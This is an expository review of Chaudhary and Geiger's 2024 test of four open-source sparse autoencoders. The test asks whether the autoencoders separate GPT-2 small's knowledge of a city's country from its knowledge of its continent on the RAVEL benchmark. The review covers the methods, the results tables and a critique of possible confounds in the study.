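# Chaudhary and Geiger's test of open-source sparse autoencoders on factual knowledge in GPT-2 small

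## Sparse autoencoders and the RAVEL benchmark before the study

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether four public sparse autoencoders can separate a small language model's knowledge of which country a city is in from its knowledge of which continent the city is in. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of candidate concepts, with only a few active at once. Three of the four did worse than the model's own neurons, the fourth did about as well as the neurons, and all four did much worse than a method that learns its features from examples of the right answer.

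The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Researchers disagree about what those parts are.

GPT-2 small is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector of 768 numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes in the vector through a linear projection, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. All layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, so the information needed to complete "Paris is a city in the country of" with "France" has to travel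 through it.

Analyzing the vector one number at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that a single neuron in one small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An analyst learns little from knowing that it is active, and changing its value disturbs several things at once.

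Chaudhary and Geiger use "neuron" in a slightly different sense, to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is even less likely to be a natural unit. The neurons in the Bricken study sit inside a layer and each has its own nonlinear activation, whereas the maps into and out of the residual stream are essentially all linear. One could rotate the residual stream, adjust the connected matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but entirely different coordinates. In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model took extreme values. They suspected the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But their models trained just as well with a random rotation between the layers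 and the stream. There is therefore little reason to expect the coordinates to line up with the model's concepts, even when they outperform an SAE.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent many more concepts by giving them directions that overlap. The overlaps cause interference, but most concepts are absent from most text, so few overlapping concepts are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

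Bricken and colleagues first tried to keep neurons from responding to several unrelated inputs by training models with very sparse activations, but they abandoned this approach. A toy model with one on/off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different token, shows why. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so reducing the loss leads to a neuron that responds to two inputs. The researchers instead used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training.

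### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the model's own space, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are on, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following quantity, averaged over a very large sample of hidden vectors:

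$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, so a larger $\lambda$ forces the SAE to use fewer or weaker features. The SAE learns these features without anyone specifying what they should mean.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated it but only 0.13 percent of the training tokens. Switching that feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to the residual stream. They could change a model's choice of name by copying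 feature values from one sentence to another, and they needed fewer changes than with principal components, a standard statistical way of choosing directions.

A low loss doesn't establish any of this, because the loss only compares vectors with vectors and doesn't involve the model's output. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that an SAE's features could in principle reflect only patterns in the text and have no bearing on what the network does. They also spent some time looking for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality, but found none satisfactory.

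Later experiments on artificial data, where the right features are known, showed that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs better with wrong features than with the right ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated vectors from 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained an SAE that could use only about 5 at a time. It reached a squared error of 2.73 by blending features that tend to occur together. An SAE built from the true features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88.

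In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 features of widely varying frequency in 100 dimensions. Three of the designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, a top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input, recovered 43 percent, which suggests that the design matters a good deal. Real language models may differ from this synthetic setup, but the results show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well with mostly wrong features. Researchers therefore have to change features and observe the output to find out which ones a model uses.

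### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

The standard way to test what features encode is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the values of the features under test. They then run it on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and replace the values of those features with the recorded ones, leaving the other features unchanged. If the model's answer changes from Europe to Asia, the features carry the continent. If the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with French after the same swap, changing those features does not also change the language.

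To swap SAE features, the experimenter usually encodes both vectors, exchanges the chosen activations, decodes the result and puts the decoded vector back into the model. This loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this loss by adding only the change in the chosen features to the original vector, which keeps the unreconstructed part.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a search method called distributed alignment search (DAS) on the same operation. It is based on the premise that a concept may lie along a direction that spans many neurons, so that no selection of individual neurons will isolate it. They illustrate this with a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The hidden layer rotates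 the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. The output is the sum of the two hidden numbers minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true".

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input across should make the answer true. Copying the first hidden number gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false, because that number mixes the two inputs. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives 0.08, which is true. The network therefore has the right structure, but along a different set of axes.

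In a language model nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it:

1. Start from a random orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates a vector without stretching it. The rotated coordinates mean nothing yet.
2. Run the model on the base and source prompts and rotate both hidden vectors with $R$.
3. Overwrite a chosen set of the base vector's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate back with $R^{-1}$ and let the model finish the base prompt.
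5. Compare the output with the answer the model ought to give if only the target concept had changed, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Only the directions that span the chosen coordinates matter for the edit. If the rows of a matrix $W$ hold those $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the new hidden vector is

$$h' = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

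A rotation is exactly reversible, so unlike an SAE it introduces no reconstruction error.

DAS has a large advantage over an SAE in the fifth step, because the experimenter trains DAS to find a chosen concept by supplying the right answer for every pair of prompts. An SAE is trained only on activations, and someone has to work out afterwards what its features stand for. A DAS score is therefore best read as an estimate of how well some set of linear directions could do, and an unsupervised method is unlikely to beat it.

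Supervised methods can also find structure that training did not create. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained random networks, it had no success on small ones, but it began to find random structure it could exploit once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input.

### RAVEL

By early 2024 researchers had several ways of rewriting a hidden vector and no common test of whether any of them isolates a concept. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, supplied one in February of that year, with Geiger among the authors. The name stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. The dataset covers five types of entity, each with several attributes that a model might know:

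| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

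Before testing any method on a given model, the experimenter keeps mainly the entities and prompts that the model gets right. The method under test then proposes a set of features $F$ for an attribute $A$, and interchange interventions score the proposal. Write $E$ for the base entity, $E'$ for the source entity, $A_E$ for the value of $A$ for $E$, and $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ for the model's answer to base prompt $x$ after $F$ has taken its values from source prompt $x'$. Here $x$ is a prompt about $A$, $x^*$ is a prompt about some other attribute $A^*$, and $n$ is the number of other attributes:

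$$\text{Cause} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\text{Iso} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big]$$

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The cause score is the share of swaps in which the targeted attribute takes the source's value. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep the base's values, and the disentangle score is the average of the two.

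A perfect score on RAVEL may be unattainable because a city's country determines its continent. If a "country" feature were perfectly isolated, using it to change Paris's country to Japan would make the model place Paris in both Japan and Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, and treat that as a finding about the model.

They also split the data in two ways, to see whether a feature holds up beyond the examples used to find it. The entity split tests on unseen entities with familiar prompts, and the context split on unseen prompts with familiar entities. Their test model was Llama2-7B, with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream. They intervened at the last token of the entity's name and averaged the scores over the five entity types:

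| Method | What guides it | Entity split (%) | Context split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the full vector | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | no labels for learning features; attribute labels for choosing them | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons, learned selection | correct answers after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | correct answers after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, plus a penalty for disturbing other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

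An intervention that changed nothing would score close to 50, because its isolation score would be nearly perfect and its cause score nearly zero. On average, the SAE scored about the same.

On the entity split for cities, the SAE features scored 82.5 on isolation for continent but only 15.2 on cause, so they seldom changed the answer. For country, they scored 70.0 on cause but only 40.4 on isolation, because the swap also changed other attributes. Multi-task DAS scored 92.1 and 69.2 on the two measures for continent, and 82.7 and 65.6 for country. Llama2-7B therefore represents the two facts in largely separable directions, which this SAE did not find.

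This result doesn't establish how well SAEs work in general. Huang and colleagues trained their own, with 16,384 features, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, far less data than the billions of activations used for the SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They then used a linear classifier to pick features that predict each attribute, but such features can have little effect on the model's output. Interventions directly guided the selection of the neurons in the table, which may explain part of their lead over the SAE. Huang and colleagues also warn that the SAE's reconstruction error makes it less faithful to the model, a problem that none of the other methods has.

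This earlier work had not shown how well public, general-purpose SAEs would perform if their features were selected by the same procedure as the neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger tested four SAEs for GPT-2 small, using a learned on/off mask to select features in every space.

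## How the study tested four autoencoders

Chaudhary and Geiger posted their paper on 5 September 2024. Both belonged to the Pr(Ai)²R Group, or Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, a remote non-profit that Geiger started in October 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for the group's research, course materials and mentorship programme. Chaudhary, who worked there as a research engineer under Geiger until September 2024, led the study. The two researchers reported using 36 hours of computing time on a single graphics card.

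### The forty cities

GPT-2 small is a weak model by RAVEL's standards, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples before every question. The country prompt begins "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada", does the same for Beijing, Miami, Santiago and London, then names the city under test and stops after "country of". The continent prompt uses the same five cities with their continents. The study uses one template for each attribute, whereas RAVEL has 150 for cities.

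Chaudhary and Geiger kept a city only if GPT-2 small knew both its country and its continent. They also dropped every city whose name takes more than one token, to simplify the task and give the SAEs the best chance of success. With a one-token name, there is a single vector above the city to intervene on. This left 40 of the 3,552 cities in RAVEL. Since the model can answer both questions about all 40, a wrong answer after a swap can be attributed to the intervention rather than to a gap in the model's knowledge.

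Each test uses a base city and a source city. Forty cities give 40 × 40 = 1,600 ordered pairs, which matches the study's 1,600 interventions that target the country and 1,600 that target the continent. Each set must therefore include the forty pairs in which a city is its own source. It also includes pairs from the same continent, where the correct continent is the same whether or not the swap has any effect. For comparison, Chaudhary and Geiger also scored an empty intervention, which swaps no features.

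Chaudhary and Geiger randomly split the 3,200 interventions into 2,240 for training (70 percent), 320 for validation (10 percent) and 640 for testing (20 percent). They split pairs of cities rather than individual cities, whereas RAVEL's entity split keeps some entities out of training altogether.

### What a successful swap looks like

Take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source. The study learns one set of "country" features and one set of "continent" features, and tries each set on both prompts:

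| Features copied from Tokyo | Correct answer to "Paris is a city in the country of" | Correct answer to "Paris is a city in the continent of" |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe |
| Country | Japan | Europe |
| Continent | France | Asia |

Each row after the first has one answer that must change and one that must stay the same, corresponding to RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, respectively.

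The paper's introduction mistakenly gives Europe instead of Asia as the correct output after the continent features are swapped. The methods section and the appendix give the correct rule, which is that the targeted attribute takes the source city's value and the other attribute keeps the base city's.

The swap takes place in the residual stream at the city's name, after one of the model's twelve blocks. Chaudhary and Geiger concentrated on the early layers because they wanted layers where DAS clearly outperforms the neurons. If DAS, the best available rotation, did no better than the neurons, an SAE would have no room to improve on them.

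GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector above "Paris" can depend on the five examples before it but not on the words after it. Those examples already name either countries or continents. The vector may therefore carry some information about which question is coming, along with facts about Paris. The study did not test for this.

### Four ways to train an SAE

All four SAEs came from other researchers, who had trained them on general text without any thought of cities.

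| SAE | What keeps the features sparse | What else training minimises | Layers in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | penalty on total activation | error in the rebuilt vector | 0 to 11 |
| OpenAI | only the $k$ strongest features stay on | error in the rebuilt vector | 0 to 11 |
| Apollo e2e | penalty on total activation | change in the model's output | 1, 5, 9 |
| Apollo e2e+ds | penalty on total activation | change in the model's output, and error at later layers | 1, 5, 9 |

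The Bloom SAE is the standard kind. Bloom (2024) released twelve SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Their training loss added a third term to the usual two, meant to revive features that had stopped firing. Just after publication, someone told Bloom about a bug in this third term. Bloom looked into it and judged the SAEs still quite good.

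GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy loss of about 3.3 on ordinary text. Replacing the real vector with a Bloom reconstruction gave a loss between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. A reader of the post objected that a rise of 0.3 is substantial, roughly the difference in loss between models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters in another family. The loss is averaged over all sorts of text, so it is weak evidence of whether the reconstruction preserves information about which country a particular city is in.

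The OpenAI SAE changes how features switch on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, pointed out that the usual penalty on activations doesn't just turn features off. It also shrinks the ones that stay on, since a smaller activation costs less. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

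The penalty is unnecessary because $k$ sets the number of active features directly. Before encoding, Gao and colleagues subtract the average of the vector's 768 numbers from each number and scale the result to length one. They released a suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, but Chaudhary and Geiger don't report the number of features or the value of $k$ for the ones they used.

Earlier results gave some reason to expect this SAE to beat the neurons. Gao and colleagues had assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. On GPT-2 small, their top-k features generally did better than those of standard SAEs, and both did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream. But these tasks test how well a feature predicts a label, whereas RAVEL tests how changing features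 affects the model's answers.

The two Apollo SAEs came out of a complaint about the standard loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that a feature can matter a lot for rebuilding the vector and very little for the model's output, so an SAE trained on reconstruction may spend much of its capacity on the wrong things. Their end-to-end (e2e) SAE drops the reconstruction term. During training, the SAE's output replaces the real vector, the rest of the frozen model runs on it, and the loss compares the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$:

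$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Chaudhary and Geiger describe the output term as an addition to the standard loss, but in Braun and colleagues' formulas it replaces the reconstruction term. The e2e SAE is therefore not trained to return a vector close to its input, so a large reconstruction error is unsurprising.

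End-to-end (e2e) training achieved the efficiency that Braun and colleagues were after. They compared three SAEs at the input to block 6 (counting from zero) that raised the model's loss by similar amounts (0.125 to 0.145). The standard SAE had an average of 69 features active at a time, while the e2e SAE had only 28.

The drawback is that the e2e SAE's output led to quite different vectors in the later layers, even though the final predictions were similar. The model may have been reaching the same answer by another route. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use the features to explain how the model normally works. The second Apollo SAE, e2e+ds (for "downstream"), adds a penalty for departing from the original vectors $a^{(k)}$ at each later layer $k$:

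$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's own layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so this version can also return a vector that differs from its input. It needed 37 active features in the same comparison, and the vectors in later layers stayed about as close to the originals as they did with the standard SAE.

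Braun and colleagues trained both Apollo SAEs on about 410 million tokens, and each SAE starts with 46,080 features. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 small at only three depths, the inputs to blocks 2, 6 and 10. Chaudhary and Geiger number these depths by the preceding block, as layers 1, 5 and 9.

### Learning which features to swap

None of these SAEs comes with a label on the feature for "country", if there is one. Someone has to pick the features, and a poor choice would make a good SAE look bad. Chaudhary and Geiger left the choice to gradient descent, using a method called differential binary masking. Every feature gets a trainable weight $m$, which determines how much of its value comes from the source prompt:

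$$f = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot f_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot f_{\text{source}}$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ denotes feature-by-feature multiplication. A feature with a large positive weight takes Tokyo's value, one with a large negative weight keeps Paris's, and one with a weight of zero gets the average of the two.

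Each feature should be either swapped completely or left alone, but gradient descent can't learn an on/off choice directly, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the choice unchanged. The temperature $T$ makes the swap gradual at first and nearly all-or-nothing by the end. It starts at 10, where almost every feature is close to an even blend and the weights can still move in either direction, and falls linearly to 0.1 over 20 passes through the training data. A weight of 0.5 copies 51 percent of the source value at the start ($\sigma(0.5/10) \approx 0.51$) and 99 percent at the end ($\sigma(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.99$).

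Most of that hardening comes very late. If the weight stayed at 0.5 throughout, it would copy 52 percent at the halfway point and only 61 percent after 18 of the 20 passes. A weight that finished very close to zero, such as 0.01, would never become an on/off choice, because it would still copy 52 percent at the end.

To train the "country" mask on an SAE, the experimenter runs GPT-2 small on the Paris and Tokyo prompts and uses the SAE to encode the vector at each city name. The experimenter then blends the two lists of features according to the mask, decodes the result and lets the model finish the Paris prompt. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and the right answer from the table above. It trains the mask to select features that change the answer from France to Japan on country prompts without changing the answer Europe on continent prompts. The mask is therefore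 trained for isolation as well as cause, much as in multi-task DAS in RAVEL. GPT-2 small and the SAE stay fixed.

The loss has no term that rewards a small selection, so the mask can select any number of features. Selecting most SAE features makes no difference, because a feature that is off for both Paris and Tokyo is zero in both lists, and replacing one zero with another changes nothing. The neurons are residual-stream coordinates, which are almost never exactly zero, so selecting almost any of them has some effect.

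The neuron baseline uses the same procedure without the encoding and decoding, so its mask has 768 weights, one for each coordinate of the vector. The DAS skyline first rotates the vector, then applies the mask to the 768 rotated coordinates, and training adjusts the rotation and the mask together. This gives DAS far more freedom to fit the task, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, while the neuron mask has 768 weights and the Bloom SAE's mask has about 25,000. The comparison between neurons and SAEs is more even, since someone else had already fixed the features in both cases and the study trains only the mask.

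One step in the SAE swaps remains unclear. Write $h$ for the original vector above Paris, $D$ for the decoder, $f_{\text{base}}$ for Paris's features and $f$ for the blended ones. The experimenter can put either of two vectors back into the model:

$$h' = D(f) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + D(f) - D(f_{\text{base}})$$

With the first, if the SAE failed to reconstruct the information about which country Paris is in, the model gets the answer wrong before any feature has changed, and the score reflects poor reconstruction as much as poor features. The second is the correction that Cunningham and colleagues used. Chaudhary and Geiger don't state which they used, so anyone repeating the test would have to find out from the code, which Chaudhary released as SAE-Ravel.

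Chaudhary and Geiger measured reconstruction separately. For each SAE, they ran the base prompts using the rebuilt vector without swapping any features. They recorded the average squared error of the rebuilt vectors and how often the model still output the right country or continent.

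## What the study found and how much its numbers show

Chaudhary and Geiger give detailed results at two depths in GPT-2 small, after the second block (layer 1, counting from zero) and after the sixth (layer 5). Each number below is a disentangle score, in percent, on swaps that played no part in training:

| Feature space | Layer 1, country target | Layer 1, continent target | Layer 5, country target | Layer 5, continent target |
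|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo e2e SAE | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo e2e+ds SAE | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

DAS scores about 95 in the first seven layers. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that GPT-2 small encodes a city's country and continent in separate linear subspaces, and that an SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could match DAS. The DAS score drops after layer 7, which they attribute to the model moving its knowledge away from the city's token position. They take the neurons' score of about 70 as a sign that single coordinates mix the two facts and that a rotation is needed to separate them.

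The Bloom and Apollo SAEs score below the neurons at every layer where the study tested them, which Chaudhary and Geiger take to mean that these SAEs entangle the two facts even more than the neurons do. Only the OpenAI SAE scores about as well as the neurons. It is also the only one with the top-k design, which had already outperformed the standard design on sparsity and reconstruction. Chaudhary and Geiger call their evaluation limited but suggest that their ranking tracks progress in SAE research. They also report that the model loses some of its knowledge of cities when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

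### What copying everything would score

A disentangle score of 72 suggests that the neurons separate the two facts much of the time. The accuracies behind the score suggest otherwise. Here they are for layer 1, in percent, with the share of active features that each mask copies from the source city:

| Feature space | Country target: share copied | Country changes | Continent stays | Continent target: share copied | Continent changes | Country stays |
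|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 89 | 96 | 46 | 12 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 71 | 95 | 51 | 32 | 49 | 97 |
| DAS | 76 | 94 | 93 | 21 | 94 | 99 |

With neurons, the model nearly always gives the desired country but gives the desired continent only about half the time. A mask that does nothing to separate the facts could produce the same pattern.

Suppose the country is the target and the mask copies the whole vector. Copying Tokyo into the Paris prompt makes the model answer Japan, which is correct, and Asia, which is wrong because the continent should have stayed Europe. Copying Berlin instead gives Germany and Europe. Both answers count as correct, although the swap has separated nothing. The score therefore depends on how many pairs of cities happen to share a continent. Call that percentage $p$, and call the percentage that share a country $q$. If a full copy transfers everything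 the model knows about the city, the scores are:

| Target | Copy everything | Copy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Country | $(100 + p)/2$ | $(100 + q)/2$ |
| Continent | $(100 + q)/2$ | $(100 + p)/2$ |

Two cities in the same country are also on the same continent, so $q$ can't be larger than $p$. A mask that can't separate the facts does best by copying everything for the country and nothing for the continent. The trained neuron mask comes close, at 89 percent and 12 percent. If $p$ is about 47, this strategy scores 73.5 on both targets, slightly more than the neurons and about the same as the best SAE.

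So the neurons and the OpenAI SAE may not be separating the two facts at all, though this is an inference because Chaudhary and Geiger don't report $p$. A $p$ of 47 requires a lopsided list of cities. For example, 26 of the 40 on one continent and 8, 4 and 2 on three others would give 47.5. If the cities were split evenly across five continents, $p$ would be 20, copying everything would score only 60, and the neurons' 72 would reflect real separation. A lopsided list is plausible, since the study kept only cities that have one-token names and that a small English-language model can place.

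The share copied doesn't prove the point either, because DAS also copies most of its coordinates for the country and few for the continent. DAS differs in getting both answers right. The stronger hint is that neurons and OpenAI features have almost the same pair of accuracies, even though they divide up the vector very differently.

The inference is easy to check directly. The study's layer-by-layer graph has dotted lines showing the score for an empty intervention, which copies nothing. For the continent target, that score is exactly $(100 + p)/2$, so a line near 73 would confirm the inference and one well below 73 would refute it. Counting the continents in the city list would test it equally well. For the country target, the empty intervention is too weak a baseline because copying everything scores at least as high. Huang and colleagues included a full-vector swap among their baselines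 for Llama2-7B, and including one in the GPT-2 study would have made its results easier to interpret.

The two targets are also nearly the same test, so a method's score on one adds little information to its score on the other. Suppose a country mask copies some features from Tokyo into Paris. A continent mask that copies all the remaining features from Paris into Tokyo produces the same mixed vector, and the right answers are Japan and Europe in both cases. The match isn't exact, because the blocks before the swap have already passed information about the original city to later words. But this near match would explain why the shares copied for the two targets add up to roughly 100 in each row, and why most pairs of disentangle scores differ by two points or less.

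The OpenAI SAE may separate the facts slightly at layer 5. Its rebuilt vector preserves roughly 90 percent of the model's answers there, so copying everything should leave the continent correct in about 42 percent of cases (90 percent of 47), but the actual figure is 53 percent. The difference could reflect real separation, or the damaged model could be giving a common continent that is often correct by chance.

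### Entanglement or damage

Poor reconstruction can also lower an SAE's score. The study's appendix gives the squared error of each rebuilt vector and the percentage of prompts that the model still answers correctly with it. In each cell the first number is for the prompts in the country-target set and the second for those in the continent-target set:

| SAE | Layer 1 error | Layer 1 correct (%) | Layer 5 error | Layer 5 correct (%) |
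|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 152 / 158 | 95 / 95 | 644 / 652 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom | 551 / 516 | 56 / 47 | 937 / 1,044 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo e2e | 2,246 / 2,307 | 67 / 35 | 2,383 / 2,576 | 84 / 76 |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 2,130 / 2,123 | 1 / 0 | 2,354 / 2,318 | 83 / 61 |

The main results disagree with the appendix in two places. At layer 5, they swap the numbers for the e2e and e2e+ds SAEs. At layer 1, they list the Apollo errors for the continent set as 2,576 and 2,318, which are the layer-5 values.

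The reversed labels affect one of the paper's conclusions. Chaudhary and Geiger say that at layer 5 the e2e+ds SAE preserves about as much city knowledge as the OpenAI and Bloom SAEs despite its large error, which they call weak evidence for end-to-end training. According to the appendix, that description fits the plain e2e SAE better, because the e2e+ds SAE preserves only 61 percent on the continent set. The reversal may also affect the Apollo disentangle scores at layer 5, but those are almost identical.

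The Bloom SAE's scores don't show that its features entangle country and continent more than neurons do. At layer 1, damage to the model's knowledge could account for most of the poor result. The paper is unclear about whether the experimenters put the decoded vector back into the model. If they did, even a perfect choice of features would probably score not much above 52, the average of 56 and 47, and the SAE scored 43 and 45. At layer 5, where the SAE preserves far more of the model's knowledge, its scores rise to 64 and 62.

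This SAE does a surprising amount of damage at layer 1. Bloom reported that it explains 98 percent of the variance there and raises the model's average loss on ordinary text by only about 0.03, though that average is weak evidence of its effect on city names.

Another possibility is that Chaudhary and Geiger fed Bloom's SAEs vectors from the wrong depth. The configuration on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, shows that Bloom trained the layer-1 SAE on the vector entering block 1, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger read the vector leaving each block. Matching SAEs to blocks by number would therefore cause this error. They don't explain how they matched the Bloom SAEs to layers, but their numbering of the Apollo SAEs accounts for the shift, so they may well have handled Bloom's correctly too.

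The results for the Apollo e2e+ds SAE at layer 1 are harder to explain. When the model runs on this SAE's reconstructed vector, it answers 1 percent of the country-set prompts correctly and none of the continent-set prompts. Yet when the mask swaps the SAE's features to change the country, the model gives the right country 86 percent of the time. A mask only chooses between the features of two cities, so it shouldn't be able to restore information that the SAE has lost. The e2e SAE shows a smaller gap, with 84 percent correct after swaps, compared with 67 percent on the country set and 35 percent on the continent set after reconstruction alone.

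One explanation is that the swaps added only the change in the features to the original vector, while the reconstruction test replaced the whole vector. In that case, reconstruction damage would not explain the low swap scores of any SAE in the study. Another explanation is a mistake in the reconstruction test. Braun and colleagues found that their released e2e+ds SAEs raise the model's loss at this depth by between 0.015 and 0.039. An SAE could wipe out nearly all knowledge of cities and still have a low average loss, but finding both together is a reason to suspect a mistake in the test.

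Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much damage an SAE does. At layer 11, the Bloom SAE has a squared error of about 850,000, yet the model answers every prompt correctly. At layer 1, with an error of about 550, the model loses around half of its correct answers. Layer 11 is the last block, so no later block can carry information from the city's position to the end of the prompt, and any vector at that position would have given the same result.

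The OpenAI SAE does the least damage at layer 1 but preserves only 79 and 70 percent at layer 7. Repeating the swaps with the unreconstructed part of the vector added back would remove this source of error and test the features more cleanly.

### Could DAS have fitted the forty cities?

The study splits pairs of cities, rather than individual cities, between the training and test sets, so the cities in the test pairs almost certainly appear many times in training too. DAS could therefore find directions that work only for these 40 cities, even though it can't memorise the answer for each test pair.

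Forty vectors in a space of 768 dimensions are normally linearly independent, so a linear classifier can fit any labels to them, including random ones. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama2-7B's hidden vectors. On new prompts about cities from the training data, the classifiers were almost perfect for every attribute. On new cities, accuracy was 96 percent for continent and 78 percent for country, but only 18 percent for latitude.

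Those figures don't rule out general directions for country and continent in GPT-2 small, since both attributes carried over fairly well in the larger model. DAS is also less likely than a classifier to find structure the model doesn't have, because its mixed vector has to make the frozen model produce the right answers.

But RAVEL also reports that multi-task DAS, the version trained to leave other attributes alone, found country features in the early layers of Llama2-7B that failed on unseen cities. Features that reliably changed the country appeared only from layer 8 of 32 onward. The isolation score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, and the best overall score came at layer 16.

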